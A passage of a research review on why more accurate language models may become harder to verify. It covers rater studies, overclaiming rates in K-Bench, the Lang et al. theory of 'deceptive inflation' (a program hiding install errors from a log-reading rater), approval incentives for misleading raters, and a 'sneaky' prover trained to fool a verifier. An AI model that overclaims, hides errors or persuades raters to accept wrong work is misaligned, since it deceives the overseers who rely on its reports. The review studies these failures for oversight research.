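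|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.8% | 24.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5% | 74.6% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.5% | 74.0% | 79.4% |

The two stronger raters' success at catching wrong steps hardly depended on which model had made them. Claude Sonnet 4, by far the weakest of the three raters, caught well over half of its own wrong steps but only a quarter of those by the other two models. Stronger models' errors are therefore harder to find mainly for raters less capable than the model that made them.

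The grading rule may have made Claude's errors look easier to catch than they are. The experts counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a rater who spotted the first error in a proof could reject everything that followed from it. Only four of Claude's 72 solutions were fully correct, and many of its steps relied on earlier mistakes. But if the rule had helped raters much, the two stronger raters should also have found Claude's errors clearly easier to catch, and for them the difference was at most 6.5 percentage points.

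On the same benchmark, weaker raters accepted nearly every step. GPT-4.1, a larger relative of one of the three raters in the v_bal experiments, accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones, as calculated from its published scores. GPT-5 caught 79% of the same wrong steps. Olympiad proofs are much harder than MMLU questions, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they suggest that DeepSeek-V3's low v_bal is partly due to the choice of small raters and that stronger ones would have caught more errors.

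Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that using a larger model to check a larger model works less well when both come from the same family. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, and compared the 21 post-trained ones as raters. As in *Variation in Verification*, better problem-solvers were usually more accurate raters overall. But they were also more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

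One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any errors left after such a check may be ones that the model and others like it tend to miss. Lu and colleagues offer a related explanation for why a second round of checking adds so little, but these counts don't prove it. Not every model has this weakness. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 caught about as many of its own wrong steps as of Claude's.

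This may also affect the comparison between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B in *Variation in Verification*, because the rater was an earlier Qwen model. Some of its leniency towards Qwen3-32B could come from the two models reasoning similarly. But the same trend appeared with raters from other model families, so this similarity can't explain all of it.

The studies from 2025 and 2026 that compare raters' verdicts on different models all use models as raters. People who know less than the model they consult are in a similar position to Claude Sonnet 4 judging GPT-5, but they may notice different faults and can look things up or ask for another explanation. Better organisation might make a stronger model's proof easier for a mathematician to check, but it might also lead a student to accept the proof. To test this, researchers would have to show answers from smaller and larger models in one family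 to readers with different levels of knowledge.

### What do newer models claim about their own work?

A related problem is whether a model claims more for its work than the work supports. In August 2026, *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine leading models the same 178 requests, which scientists and other users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research service. The models could run programs, search the web and save files. Three model judges read each final answer and a record of what the model had done, opened some of the files it had produced, and tagged any faults.

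Judges tagged overclaiming in 31.4% of their assessments, more often than any other fault. The rate ranged from 6.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it didn't track overall quality. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had similar overall scores, 7.46 and 7.62 out of 10, but their overclaiming rates were 9.7% and 32.6%. Three models scored lower than Gemini 3.6 Flash on scientific accuracy but overclaimed less often. Overclaiming was more common when users had attached files (33.9%) than when they hadn't (25.4%).

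Every model also scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 2.3 points and, like overclaiming, showed no simple relation to capability. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest scores for both, with a gap of 0.7 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored fairly well for communication (7.8) but only 5.5 for accuracy. A user who judged these models by how well their answers read would overrate Gemini's accuracy much more than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

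The judges are the main weakness of these figures. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a contestant and a judge, and it rated its own runs noticeably more favorably than the other judges did. The two lowest rates of overclaiming came from models in its family. The judges also often disagreed about the tag. While 54.4% of runs got it from at least one judge, only 12.9% got it from all three. No person scored any of the runs, and all the researchers work for K-Dense, although the company didn't develop any of the nine models.

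Brueckner and colleagues measured how often a model gives readers a misleading account of its work, but even with perfect judges, this rate wouldn't show how often readers believe that account. A model that rarely overclaims could still make false claims that nobody notices. The judges found the false claims after opening an average of four files per run and seeing a list of the model's actions. A user who reads only the final message has much less to go on, and 47.9% of runs left no file to open.

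## Why might accuracy rise without answers becoming easier to check?

In most of the comparisons so far, accuracy rose while raters caught the same share of the remaining errors or a smaller one. This could have at least four causes. The remaining errors may be harder to spot. Training may reward a model when raters accept its wrong answers. Training may also remove the clues that help readers recognise a bad answer. Finally, the explanations may never have contained much that a reader could check. Several of these causes can operate at once, but they would produce different results, so existing studies can partly separate them.

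### The remaining errors are harder

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and readers catch 90% of wrong answers to the easy ones and 30% of wrong answers to the hard ones, whichever model wrote them.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 40 (readers catch 36) | 2 (readers catch 1.8) |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 60 (readers catch 18) | 20 (readers catch 6) |
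| Accuracy | 50% | 89% |
| Catch rate | 54 of 100, or 54% | 7.8 of 22, or 35% |

The catch rate falls from 54% to 35%, although neither model writes more persuasively than the other and readers are as good as before on each kind of question. If h is the share of a model's errors that fall on hard questions, then

catch rate = 0.9 − 0.6 × h

The share of errors that fall on hard questions, h, is 60% for the weak model and 91% for the strong one. Higher accuracy alone wouldn't lower the share of errors that readers catch. A model that made half as many errors as the weak one on both kinds of question, 20 on easy ones and 30 on hard ones, would be right 75% of the time, and readers would still catch 54% of its errors. The catch rate falls here because the strong model makes 95% fewer errors than the weak one on easy questions but only 67% fewer on hard ones.

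This explanation holds only if readers miss errors on the same questions that a model finds hard, which is often but not always true. For example, a model may miscount the people in a photograph, an error almost any reader could notice. If training fixed other mistakes first, the remaining errors would be easier to catch. Developers can also aim for this result. When Pang and colleagues penalised mistakes on easily missed details more heavily, people caught a larger share of the remaining errors.

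Models make more mistakes in some of the areas where ordinary readers probably know least. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five publicly downloadable models 142 factual questions. Excluding cases where they declined to answer, the models gave wrong answers to 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones. The gap was between 21 and 25 percentage points for every model. However, the specialist group was a loose category that included clinical knowledge and a little law, and over half of it came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that models tend to get wrong. No readers judged the answers, so the study can't show whether these errors were harder to catch.

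Harder errors can't be the whole explanation. In their reading task, Wen and colleagues compared the same wrong answer before and after training, so the question couldn't have become harder. People still accepted more wrong answers after training. In *Variation in Verification*, model raters also rejected fewer errors from stronger models when the problems were the same.

When two models get different questions wrong, researchers can instead reweight the results. In the example above, they would apply the weak model's mix of errors to the strong model's catch rates, which gives 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%, the same as before. If the reweighted rate still fell, something other than the mix of errors would have to explain the fall. The wrong-answer half of v_bal does this reweighting only roughly, with two levels of difficulty, so a change in the mix of errors could still explain its fall after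 DPO.

### Approval rewards false acceptance

If training rewards a model whenever a rater accepts its answer, the model can earn more by being right more often or by getting more of its wrong answers accepted. Let a be its accuracy, c the share of right answers that raters accept and e the catch rate. Then

approval = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − e)

| | Accuracy (a) | Right answers accepted (c) | Catch rate (e) | Approval |
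|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Five more points of accuracy | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Ten fewer points of catch rate | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Misleading raters slightly more often raises approval more than a useful gain in accuracy does. From this starting point, each extra point of accuracy adds c + e − 1 = 0.6 points of approval, and each point lost from the catch rate adds 1 − a = 0.4.

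Lowering the rate at which raters catch wrong answers adds less approval as models become more accurate. At 95% accuracy, lowering it by ten points adds only half a point of approval, because only 5% of answers are wrong. Accurate models can still gain approval from persuasion, though. A smoother style may make raters more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong. If it raises both acceptance rates by five points, approval rises by five points at any level of accuracy. At 95% accuracy, that is more than the three points the model would gain by becoming perfectly accurate.

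The incentive also remains for each mistake. A wrong answer that raters reject gets no reward. In this example, raters approve the answer 90% of the time if training corrects it, but every time if training leaves it wrong and makes it completely convincing.

Real preference training is more complicated than the formula. Raters usually choose between two responses instead of accepting or rejecting one, and what a model learns depends on which changes are easy to make as well as which increase the reward most. Rewording an explanation probably takes less new ability than solving a harder problem, but that doesn't follow from the formula.

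Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the problem for raters who see only part of what a model did. They began with a standard mathematical model of RLHF, in which a rater compares two pieces of work and usually, but not always, prefers the better one:

P(prefer the first) = σ(β × (V₁ − V₂))

V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two pieces of work, σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely preferences follow the difference. Lang and colleagues replaced the true values with the values a rater would expect after seeing only part of the work. Ordinary RLHF treats the preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so with unlimited data it favours whatever looks best to the rater on average.

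Write J for the true average value of a model's behaviour and J_obs for how good it looks. The two differ by the rater's mistakes:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the work, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Suppose the behaviour that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the behaviour that is truly best. Then E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger for the best-looking behaviour, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

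Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when behaviour looks better partly because raters overestimate it more. They call it overjustification when a model gives up real value so that raters underestimate its behaviour less. They prove that, under these conditions, RLHF leads to at least one of the two, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater.

In one example, a program tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards, and the rater sees only a log. The program can keep error messages out of the log, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean either that the program never tried to install it or that it failed and hid the error. If the rater seldom suspects a hidden failure, training favours hiding errors. In simulations with an artificial rater, the program switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at the point the theory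 predicted.

Another example shows how training can produce overjustification. Installing NumPy, a mathematics library, successfully normally leaves the log empty. If the rater takes an empty log to mean that the program did nothing, training favours a long log that proves the installation happened, even though the rater would rather not read it. A model could similarly learn to write long explanations because they reassure raters, even when a short answer would serve readers better.

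Lang and colleagues show that their argument extends to DPO, since DPO learns from the same preferences. They also tested a version of RLHF that accounts for what the rater can see and believe. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The adjustment requires knowing what the rater believes about everything they can't see, which nobody knows for real raters.

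The theorem describes what goes wrong when the best-looking behaviour isn't the best, but not how often that happens in practice. It also assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum. Still, it closely fits the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, because their reward models never received the passage the arguments were about.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, make a related argument about answers that take too much work to check. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A supervisor who doesn't have the resources to look for the study will give the same fluent answer the same reward in both cases, so training on that reward can't teach the model to answer only when the study exists.

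The proof shows only that the model will behave the same way in both cases, which could mean always declining to answer. Mason and Anand observe, separately from the proof, that supervisors tend to prefer a plausible answer to a refusal. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that supervisors lack the resources to check answers. Mason and Anand restrict it to supervision of models already in use, because people preparing training data may have more time. The result therefore identifies a condition under which approval can't reward honesty, but doesn't show that ordinary RLHF meets it.

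If rewarding approval is the cause, false acceptance should rise most when raters or reward models can check least. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one copy's raters see the sources. If readers then missed as many errors from one copy as from the other, that would be evidence against the explanation. Chandna and colleagues did something close to this test when they restored the missing passages, but they measured only accuracy.

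### Training removes or distorts the cues readers use

Readers who can't tell whether an answer is right may judge it by whether it contradicts itself, sounds unsure or is clumsily written. These cues help only if wrong answers show them more often than right ones do. If training makes every answer fluent, readers lose the cues even when the model makes as many mistakes as before.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies. In the first, 16 people used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. They took contradictions as a sign that they shouldn't trust an answer, and they looked for sources. The second was a preregistered controlled experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer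 was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources, and they tested all eight combinations.

Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. But 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied less on those answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. The contradictions arose naturally when the researchers generated the responses, so these three explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, the finding helps explain the results of Wen and colleagues, whose model often contradicted itself before reinforcement learning and argued consistently for one option afterwards. If a model stops contradicting itself but its answer is still wrong, people lose one of the few signs that lead them to doubt it.

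People also respond to the length of an explanation, which can mislead them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on MMLU questions and from GPT-4o mini on trivia questions, all now old models. One group of 122 people saw the models' usual explanations. The other 179 saw explanations of three lengths, each expressing low, medium or high confidence. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest contained no reasoning, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

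Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a sentence about confidence, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no real difference.

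People did little better with the models' usual explanations, scoring between 0.59 and 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. So the models' calculations contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. People's scores improved when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. But this was a reanalysis of existing ratings, and Zhu and colleagues found little benefit when they rewrote uncertain answers to sound unsure.

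Longer answers may even be less likely to be true. Mason and Anand found that invented answers tended to be longer than factual ones, and that length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.63. A reader who trusted longer answers would do worse than chance on that test. The test included questions about syndromes and conference talks that didn't exist, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary questions.

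Confident wording has a similar effect on the people whose ratings developers use. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to write more or less assertively, or in simpler or more complex language. Separate groups of paid annotators rated the overall quality of 1,500 responses, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates. The last column of the table shows the error rate found by annotators divided by the rate found by the researchers, which is a rough upper limit on the share of faulty responses that annotators caught.

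| Instruction | Responses in which annotators marked a factual error | Responses in which researchers found one | Share caught, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, where the annotators found the fewest. The researchers' percentages are consistent with very small counts, such as 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the true error rates are uncertain. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. But sampling error wouldn't explain why the annotators' figures move in the opposite direction from the researchers'.

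The annotators were told to check facts using Wikipedia or Google, but the way they were paid may have discouraged many from doing so. They received 60 pence for each pair of responses, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes reading two responses and looking for seven kinds of error.

These results also support the idea that training for human approval rewards answers that people wrongly accept. More assertive responses received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, and factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals did. Training on such ratings could make a model more assertive and leave more of its mistakes unnoticed. At the same level of quality, annotators rated Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, as more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because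 the models differed in many other ways.

Hedging is now a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Sadi and colleagues recorded whether the five models used phrases such as "I think" without being asked to. Hedging appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A reader who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would catch 24.7% of the errors and accept 88.9% of the right answers. The mean of these two rates is 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The models were told to give accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The study also had no earlier checkpoints to compare, so it can't show whether post-training removed hedging or the models never hedged much.

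A cue can lose value even if training leaves it alone. In that study, 44% of all attempted answers were wrong, and so were 64.0% of the hedged ones. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time hedges its right and wrong answers at the same rates. The share of its hedged answers that are wrong is then

0.1 × 0.247 / (0.1 × 0.247 + 0.9 × 0.111) ≈ 0.20

Four out of five hedged answers would be right. A reader who knew this and had to accept or reject each answer without checking further should accept them all, and would catch none of the wrong ones. Part of a fall in the share of wrong answers caught could therefore come from sensible trust in a better model. That can't explain the results of Wen and colleagues or Pang and colleagues, because their raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

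If training makes errors harder to catch by removing stylistic cues, then polishing wrong answers should also make them harder to catch. The rewriting experiments by Zhu and colleagues support this for GSM8K, but on MMLU the same professional style slightly raised v_bal for all three models, by 0.009 to 0.029, so fluent prose alone isn't enough to hide errors. A stronger test would rewrite answers from before and after training in the same style. If readers still caught a smaller share of the errors made after training, the cause would have to be the content, such as fewer contradictions, or the mistakes themselves.

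### There may be little in the explanation to check

An explanation helps someone verify an answer only if checking the explanation is easier than answering the question. Fok and Weld (2024) make a similar argument in *In Search of Verifiability*. As Zhu and colleagues summarise it, explanations rarely allow people and AI to perform better together than either does alone, because the explanations don't let people check whether the AI's answer is correct. On this view, better writing or more careful reading may change how often people agree with a model without helping them agree when it is right and disagree when it is wrong.

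An explanation can make a mathematical answer easier to check without doing the same for a factual one. A reader can see that "5 × 9 = 36" is wrong without knowing anything else about the problem. An answer about Dr. Yamamoto's study might add the number of mice, the method and the journal, but this gives the reader more details to check, and the reader would still have to find the study to check them.

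Suppose an explanation contains eight statements, one of them false, and the reader has 45 seconds to check it. If each statement is a line of arithmetic that takes five seconds to check, the reader can check all eight and find the error. If each is a fact that takes 20 seconds to look up, the reader can check only two, and has a 2 in 8 chance of finding the error. Cutting the explanation to four statements, including the false one, would double that chance. So when facts are slow to check, a more detailed explanation can make an error harder to find.

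Zhu and colleagues give a similar reason why methods that work for mathematics don't carry over to factual questions, and their scores fit it. Raters missed some errors when they saw only the answer. The table shows how many of these they caught once they saw the justification, for the three small models in the paper's comparison. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Missed errors caught with the justification |
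|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64% |
| GSM8K | 52% |
| MMLU-Pro | 49% |
| MMLU | 38% |
| TruthfulQA | 34% |

The justifications helped raters find more errors in mathematics than in most of the factual tests. But the raters may know mathematics better than some other subjects, and MMLU-Pro, whose score is close to GSM8K's, includes many questions that require calculation. The scores also include verdicts that raters would have changed on a second look anyway.

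The study by Steyvers and colleagues provides more direct evidence from people, who were no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the reasoning was removed altogether. Most participants knew little about the subjects. They answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and chose the same option as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. The model's accuracy over all the questions was about 50%, so participants had some sense of where it was weak, but the explanations didn't help them find the right answer.

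If people can't check an explanation, they may take its existence as a reason to believe the answer. *Large language models help humans verify truthfulness except when they are convincingly wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants checked facts with the help of explanations written by a language model. The title gives the main result. The experiment had only 16 participants in each condition, but a much larger one by Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Explanations made people rely more on the model, including when it was wrong, although contradictions could reduce this reliance.

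Kim and colleagues also found that links to sources, unlike explanations, made people rely less on wrong answers. Links also made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did. One would expect this if the links gave readers a way to check answers that they otherwise lacked. But the result is specific to the sources in the experiment, and other studies have found that search tools built on language models often cite pages that don't support their claims.

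A lack of checkable content more easily explains why verifiability might stay flat than why it might fall. If readers could check nothing in an explanation before training and still can't afterwards, greater accuracy won't change the share of errors they catch. For that share to fall, training would also have to remove checkable content, for instance by teaching the model to skip steps or replace calculations with general statements.

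Evidence against this explanation would come from readers who can't answer a question themselves but can reliably judge an answer once they see the reasoning behind it. The study by Palod and colleagues provides a little such evidence. Seeing the model's reasoning made people about seven percentage points more accurate at judging answers to hard exam questions. The reasoning therefore helped modestly, though most of it evidently didn't help these readers.

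### What happens when only correct answers earn a reward?

The studies by Kirchner and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues suggest that people can become worse at judging a model's answers even when training rewards only correctness. When the check is complete and accurate, the reward in these cases is the model's accuracy, a, and does not depend on c or e. A convincing wrong answer earns no more than an obviously wrong one, so training does not directly push the catch rate down, but it does not keep the rate from falling either.

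Training that rewards correctness removes the mistakes that a model can most easily learn to avoid. If readers also find those mistakes easy to catch, they will catch a smaller share of the ones that remain, even if training never rewards persuasion. This explanation fits this kind of training best, and it may explain part of the drop that Pang and colleagues observed.

Approval can still have an indirect influence. Many models go through preference training before correctness training, and they may keep the style they learned there. An incomplete check, such as the two easy tests that Wen and colleagues used for programs, can also create the same incentive that Lang and colleagues describe for an uninformed human rater.

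Correctness-only training can also remove cues as a side effect. Reasoning that contradicts itself is less likely to reach the right answer, so training should make contradictions rarer, and the remaining wrong answers may then look more orderly. Refusals will probably become rarer too. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Developers can change this by penalising wrong answers. But the reward doesn't discourage a model from writing "I think the answer is 45", because a program that checks the final number gives the same reward with or without "I think".

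How training for correctness affects the checkable content of answers probably depends on the task. In mathematics, writing out intermediate steps helps a model reach the right answer, even if no one reads them. The steps may still become terse or hard to follow, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a reader understands them. For a simple factual question, the model can recall the answer without any steps, and training for correctness does nothing to make it supply evidence.

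## What does make answers easier to check, and does it cost accuracy?

Rewriting an answer's explanation while keeping the answer itself unchanged can make it easier to check without lowering accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions of this on answers from three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Changing only the wording didn't reliably help their model raters. Adding information that the original explanation lacked helped, but of the two methods for doing this, one worked only in mathematics and needed other samples, and the other needed a stronger model.

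### Rewriting, hedging and choosing between answers

Tulu also rewrote each explanation in two styles besides the professional one. The structured style numbers the steps, limits each one to a single calculation, fact or deduction, and includes any step the original skipped. The simplified style cuts repetition and padding but keeps every step and number. The table shows the average change in v_bal across the three models, calculated from the published results.

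| Style | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | −0.026 | +0.017 | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| Structured | −0.031 | +0.011 | +0.017 | +0.007 |
| Simplified | −0.066 | +0.002 | +0.015 | +0.006 |

On GSM8K, every style lowered the score for every model, and the simplified style lowered it most. The shorter explanations did less to correct raters' mistaken first verdicts. Among the errors that raters had missed when they saw only the answer, the share they caught after reading the explanation fell by 15 percentage points. Among the right answers they had first rejected, the share they then accepted fell by 10 points. Verdicts that were already correct barely changed.

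Most of the other changes are small compared with the variation between experiments. The unchanged Tulu model's score on GSM8K varies by 0.082. The rewriter was also a weak model, with 8 billion parameters. When a model of that size has to write out a skipped step, it may invent one that makes a mistake look reasonable.

Hedging is another way to change the wording. If a model is less confident when it is wrong, rewriting its least confident answers to sound unsure should warn readers about the answers most likely to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the average log-probability of the tokens in the response, the model's own rating of its confidence from 0 to 1, and the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. For each measure, they hedged the least confident k% of answers and recorded v_bal as k went from 0 to 100.

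Suppose hedging lowers the chance that a rater accepts an answer by d, and that a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones are in the hedged group. Then, roughly,

change in v_bal = ½ × d × (w − r)

When k is 0 or 100, w and r are equal, so v_bal stays the same. If wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, v_bal should peak at some k in between. For example, if the least confident half of the answers contains 70% of the wrong ones and 30% of the right ones, and d is 0.2, v_bal rises by 0.04.

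In most settings, however, the highest score came at one of the extremes, usually from hedging every answer. It was typically less than 0.02 above the original score. If the most confident answers were nearly all right, hedging them should have lowered the score. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models often don't know when they are wrong.

The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. If hedged wording hardly affects these raters, d is close to zero, the curve is almost flat, and the position of its peak is mostly due to chance. Another experiment in the paper suggests that the models' confidence contains some information about their errors. When the researchers took five answers to a question and picked the one the model rated most likely to be true, accuracy rose for all three models on both benchmarks, by 0.021 to 0.088. Steyvers and colleagues also found that models'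 probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. The information may be too weak to help raters, or vague wording may be a poor way to convey it.

Zhu and colleagues compared that method and seven other ways of picking an answer with a random choice, using one model rater and questions from MATH500 and MMLU-Pro. The other methods included picking the shortest or longest answer, or the one with the fewest or most steps. None of the eight raised v_bal for every model on both benchmarks. For Llama on MATH500, picking the answer most likely to be true raised accuracy by 0.040 but lowered v_bal by 0.050.

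The results look more consistent within each benchmark. On MATH500, picking the answer with the most steps raised v_bal for all three models, by 0.026 to 0.047. Picking the longest answer also raised it for all three. On MMLU-Pro, picking the shortest answer raised it for all three, by 0.010 to 0.037. This pattern would make sense if extra steps give raters more to check in mathematics but only more to look up in factual questions. But by chance alone, about two of the 14 usable comparisons would show a rise for all three models, so the three that did are at most weak evidence.

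### Adding information from outside the explanation

The first of the two successful methods, reflect-and-rephrase, uses the fact that a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Tulu compares the original response with several alternatives. It notes whether the final answers agree, where the steps differ and which reasoning seems more reliable, and it names any step that looks wrong. Tulu then uses this analysis to rewrite the original explanation, pointing out likely errors and wording doubtful steps tentatively. It keeps the original final answer and doesn't mention the alternatives.

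In the Shawna problem, for instance, the original answer might be 75 while most of the alternatives give 45. The rewritten explanation would still end in 75, but it might include a warning that Shawna's age of 15 seems to have been calculated with her father's ratio.

In the second method, oracle-rephrase, Tulu first splits the explanation into separate claims. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then labels each claim correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and gives a reason. Finally, Tulu rewrites the explanation, adding a visible note after every claim that Claude didn't label correct.

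The table shows how each method changed the scores. The changes in the two halves are averages over the three models, calculated from the published group scores.

| Method and benchmark | Change in v_bal, lowest to highest | Wrong-answer half | Right-answer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase, GSM8K | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, MATH500 | +0.024 to +0.061 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
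| Reflect-and-rephrase, MMLU | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase, TruthfulQA | −0.069 to +0.007 | −0.12 | +0.06 |
| Oracle-rephrase, MMLU | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Oracle-rephrase, TruthfulQA | +0.026 to +0.069 | +0.06 | +0.03 |

In mathematics, reflect-and-rephrase made raters better at catching wrong answers from every model on both benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, it made them worse at this for every model. Zhu and colleagues say this is because a factual explanation consists of separate claims that still need checking, and comparing samples doesn't check them.

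The problem could be worse when a model often repeats the same mistake. Suppose the method compares each answer with four others. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, all four will match it in only about 0.2% of cases (0.2⁴). If the model has learned a popular misconception and gives that answer 90% of the time, all four will match it in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). The analysis would then show agreement and the rewritten explanation would sound more certain, which is a particular risk on TruthfulQA.

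Oracle-rephrase improved v_bal for all three models on both factual benchmarks, but raters still missed many errors. With the notes, they caught 56% of the errors they had missed from the answer alone on MMLU, and 43% on TruthfulQA. With the original explanations, they caught 39% on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have overlooked some errors, and Tulu may have left out some claims or notes.

A more basic objection is that raters may be trusting the checker instead of checking the answers themselves, in which case their scores measure how good the checker is. If the checker flags 80 of 100 wrong answers, a reader who rejects every flagged answer and accepts the rest will catch those 80. The reader will also accept the other 20, perhaps with more confidence than before because they seem to have passed a check.

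A note can also help readers check an answer themselves. Anyone can confirm a note that 5 × 9 is 45, not 36, but a note that Dr. Yamamoto's study doesn't exist is much harder to confirm. It may still be sensible to rely on a good checker about the study, but readers who do so are trusting the checker rather than judging the answer themselves.

To help separate the two effects, researchers could add a control in which raters see only the bare answer and the checker's overall verdict. If raters caught as many errors this way as with the annotated explanation, the explanation would add nothing. Researchers could also insert some false notes and see whether raters noticed. Reflect-and-rephrase needs similar tests, because tentative wording can lead raters to reject an answer without helping them find the mistake.

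Both gains were also measured only with model raters. One rater, Claude Haiku 4.5, comes from the same company as the checker and may tend to agree with it. Zhu and colleagues didn't test either method with people, who might ignore the notes or trust them too much.

Neither method reduces accuracy, because both keep the original answer even when the analysis suggests it is wrong. This is useful in an experiment, but a developer with a better answer available would usually want to correct the mistake. Both methods also require extra computation for every answer, and oracle-rephrase needs a checker with more knowledge than the model it checks, which may not exist for the most capable models.

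### Training a model against a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues instead trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. Their prover-verifier game uses two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Depending on its prompt, it should write either correct solutions (the helpful role) or wrong ones (the sneaky role), and in both roles the solutions should convince the verifier. The verifier, a smaller model pre-trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation in the main experiment, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

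In each round of training, the researchers first train the verifier on right and wrong solutions, labelled using the known answers. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning against that verifier. Both models start the next round from their original parameters, but the verifier's training data now include solutions from the earlier provers, so it trains on more of the mistakes that earlier verifiers failed to catch.

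The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem.

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and more convincing than average | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, and more convincing than average | −V′ | V′ |
| No more convincing than average | −1 | −1 |

The sneaky role is there to stop the verifier from relying on style. If all solutions came from an honest prover, the verifier could learn that tidy solutions are usually right, and the prover could then earn a high score by writing tidy solutions. The sneaky prover supplies tidy wrong solutions, so the verifier has to detect the mistakes.

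When the researchers rewarded the prover only for correctness, it began solving each problem in several ways within one solution. Later, its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People took longer to judge its work, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to spot mistakes.

With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, the prover was considerably more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were just as legible, though not easier to check than before training.

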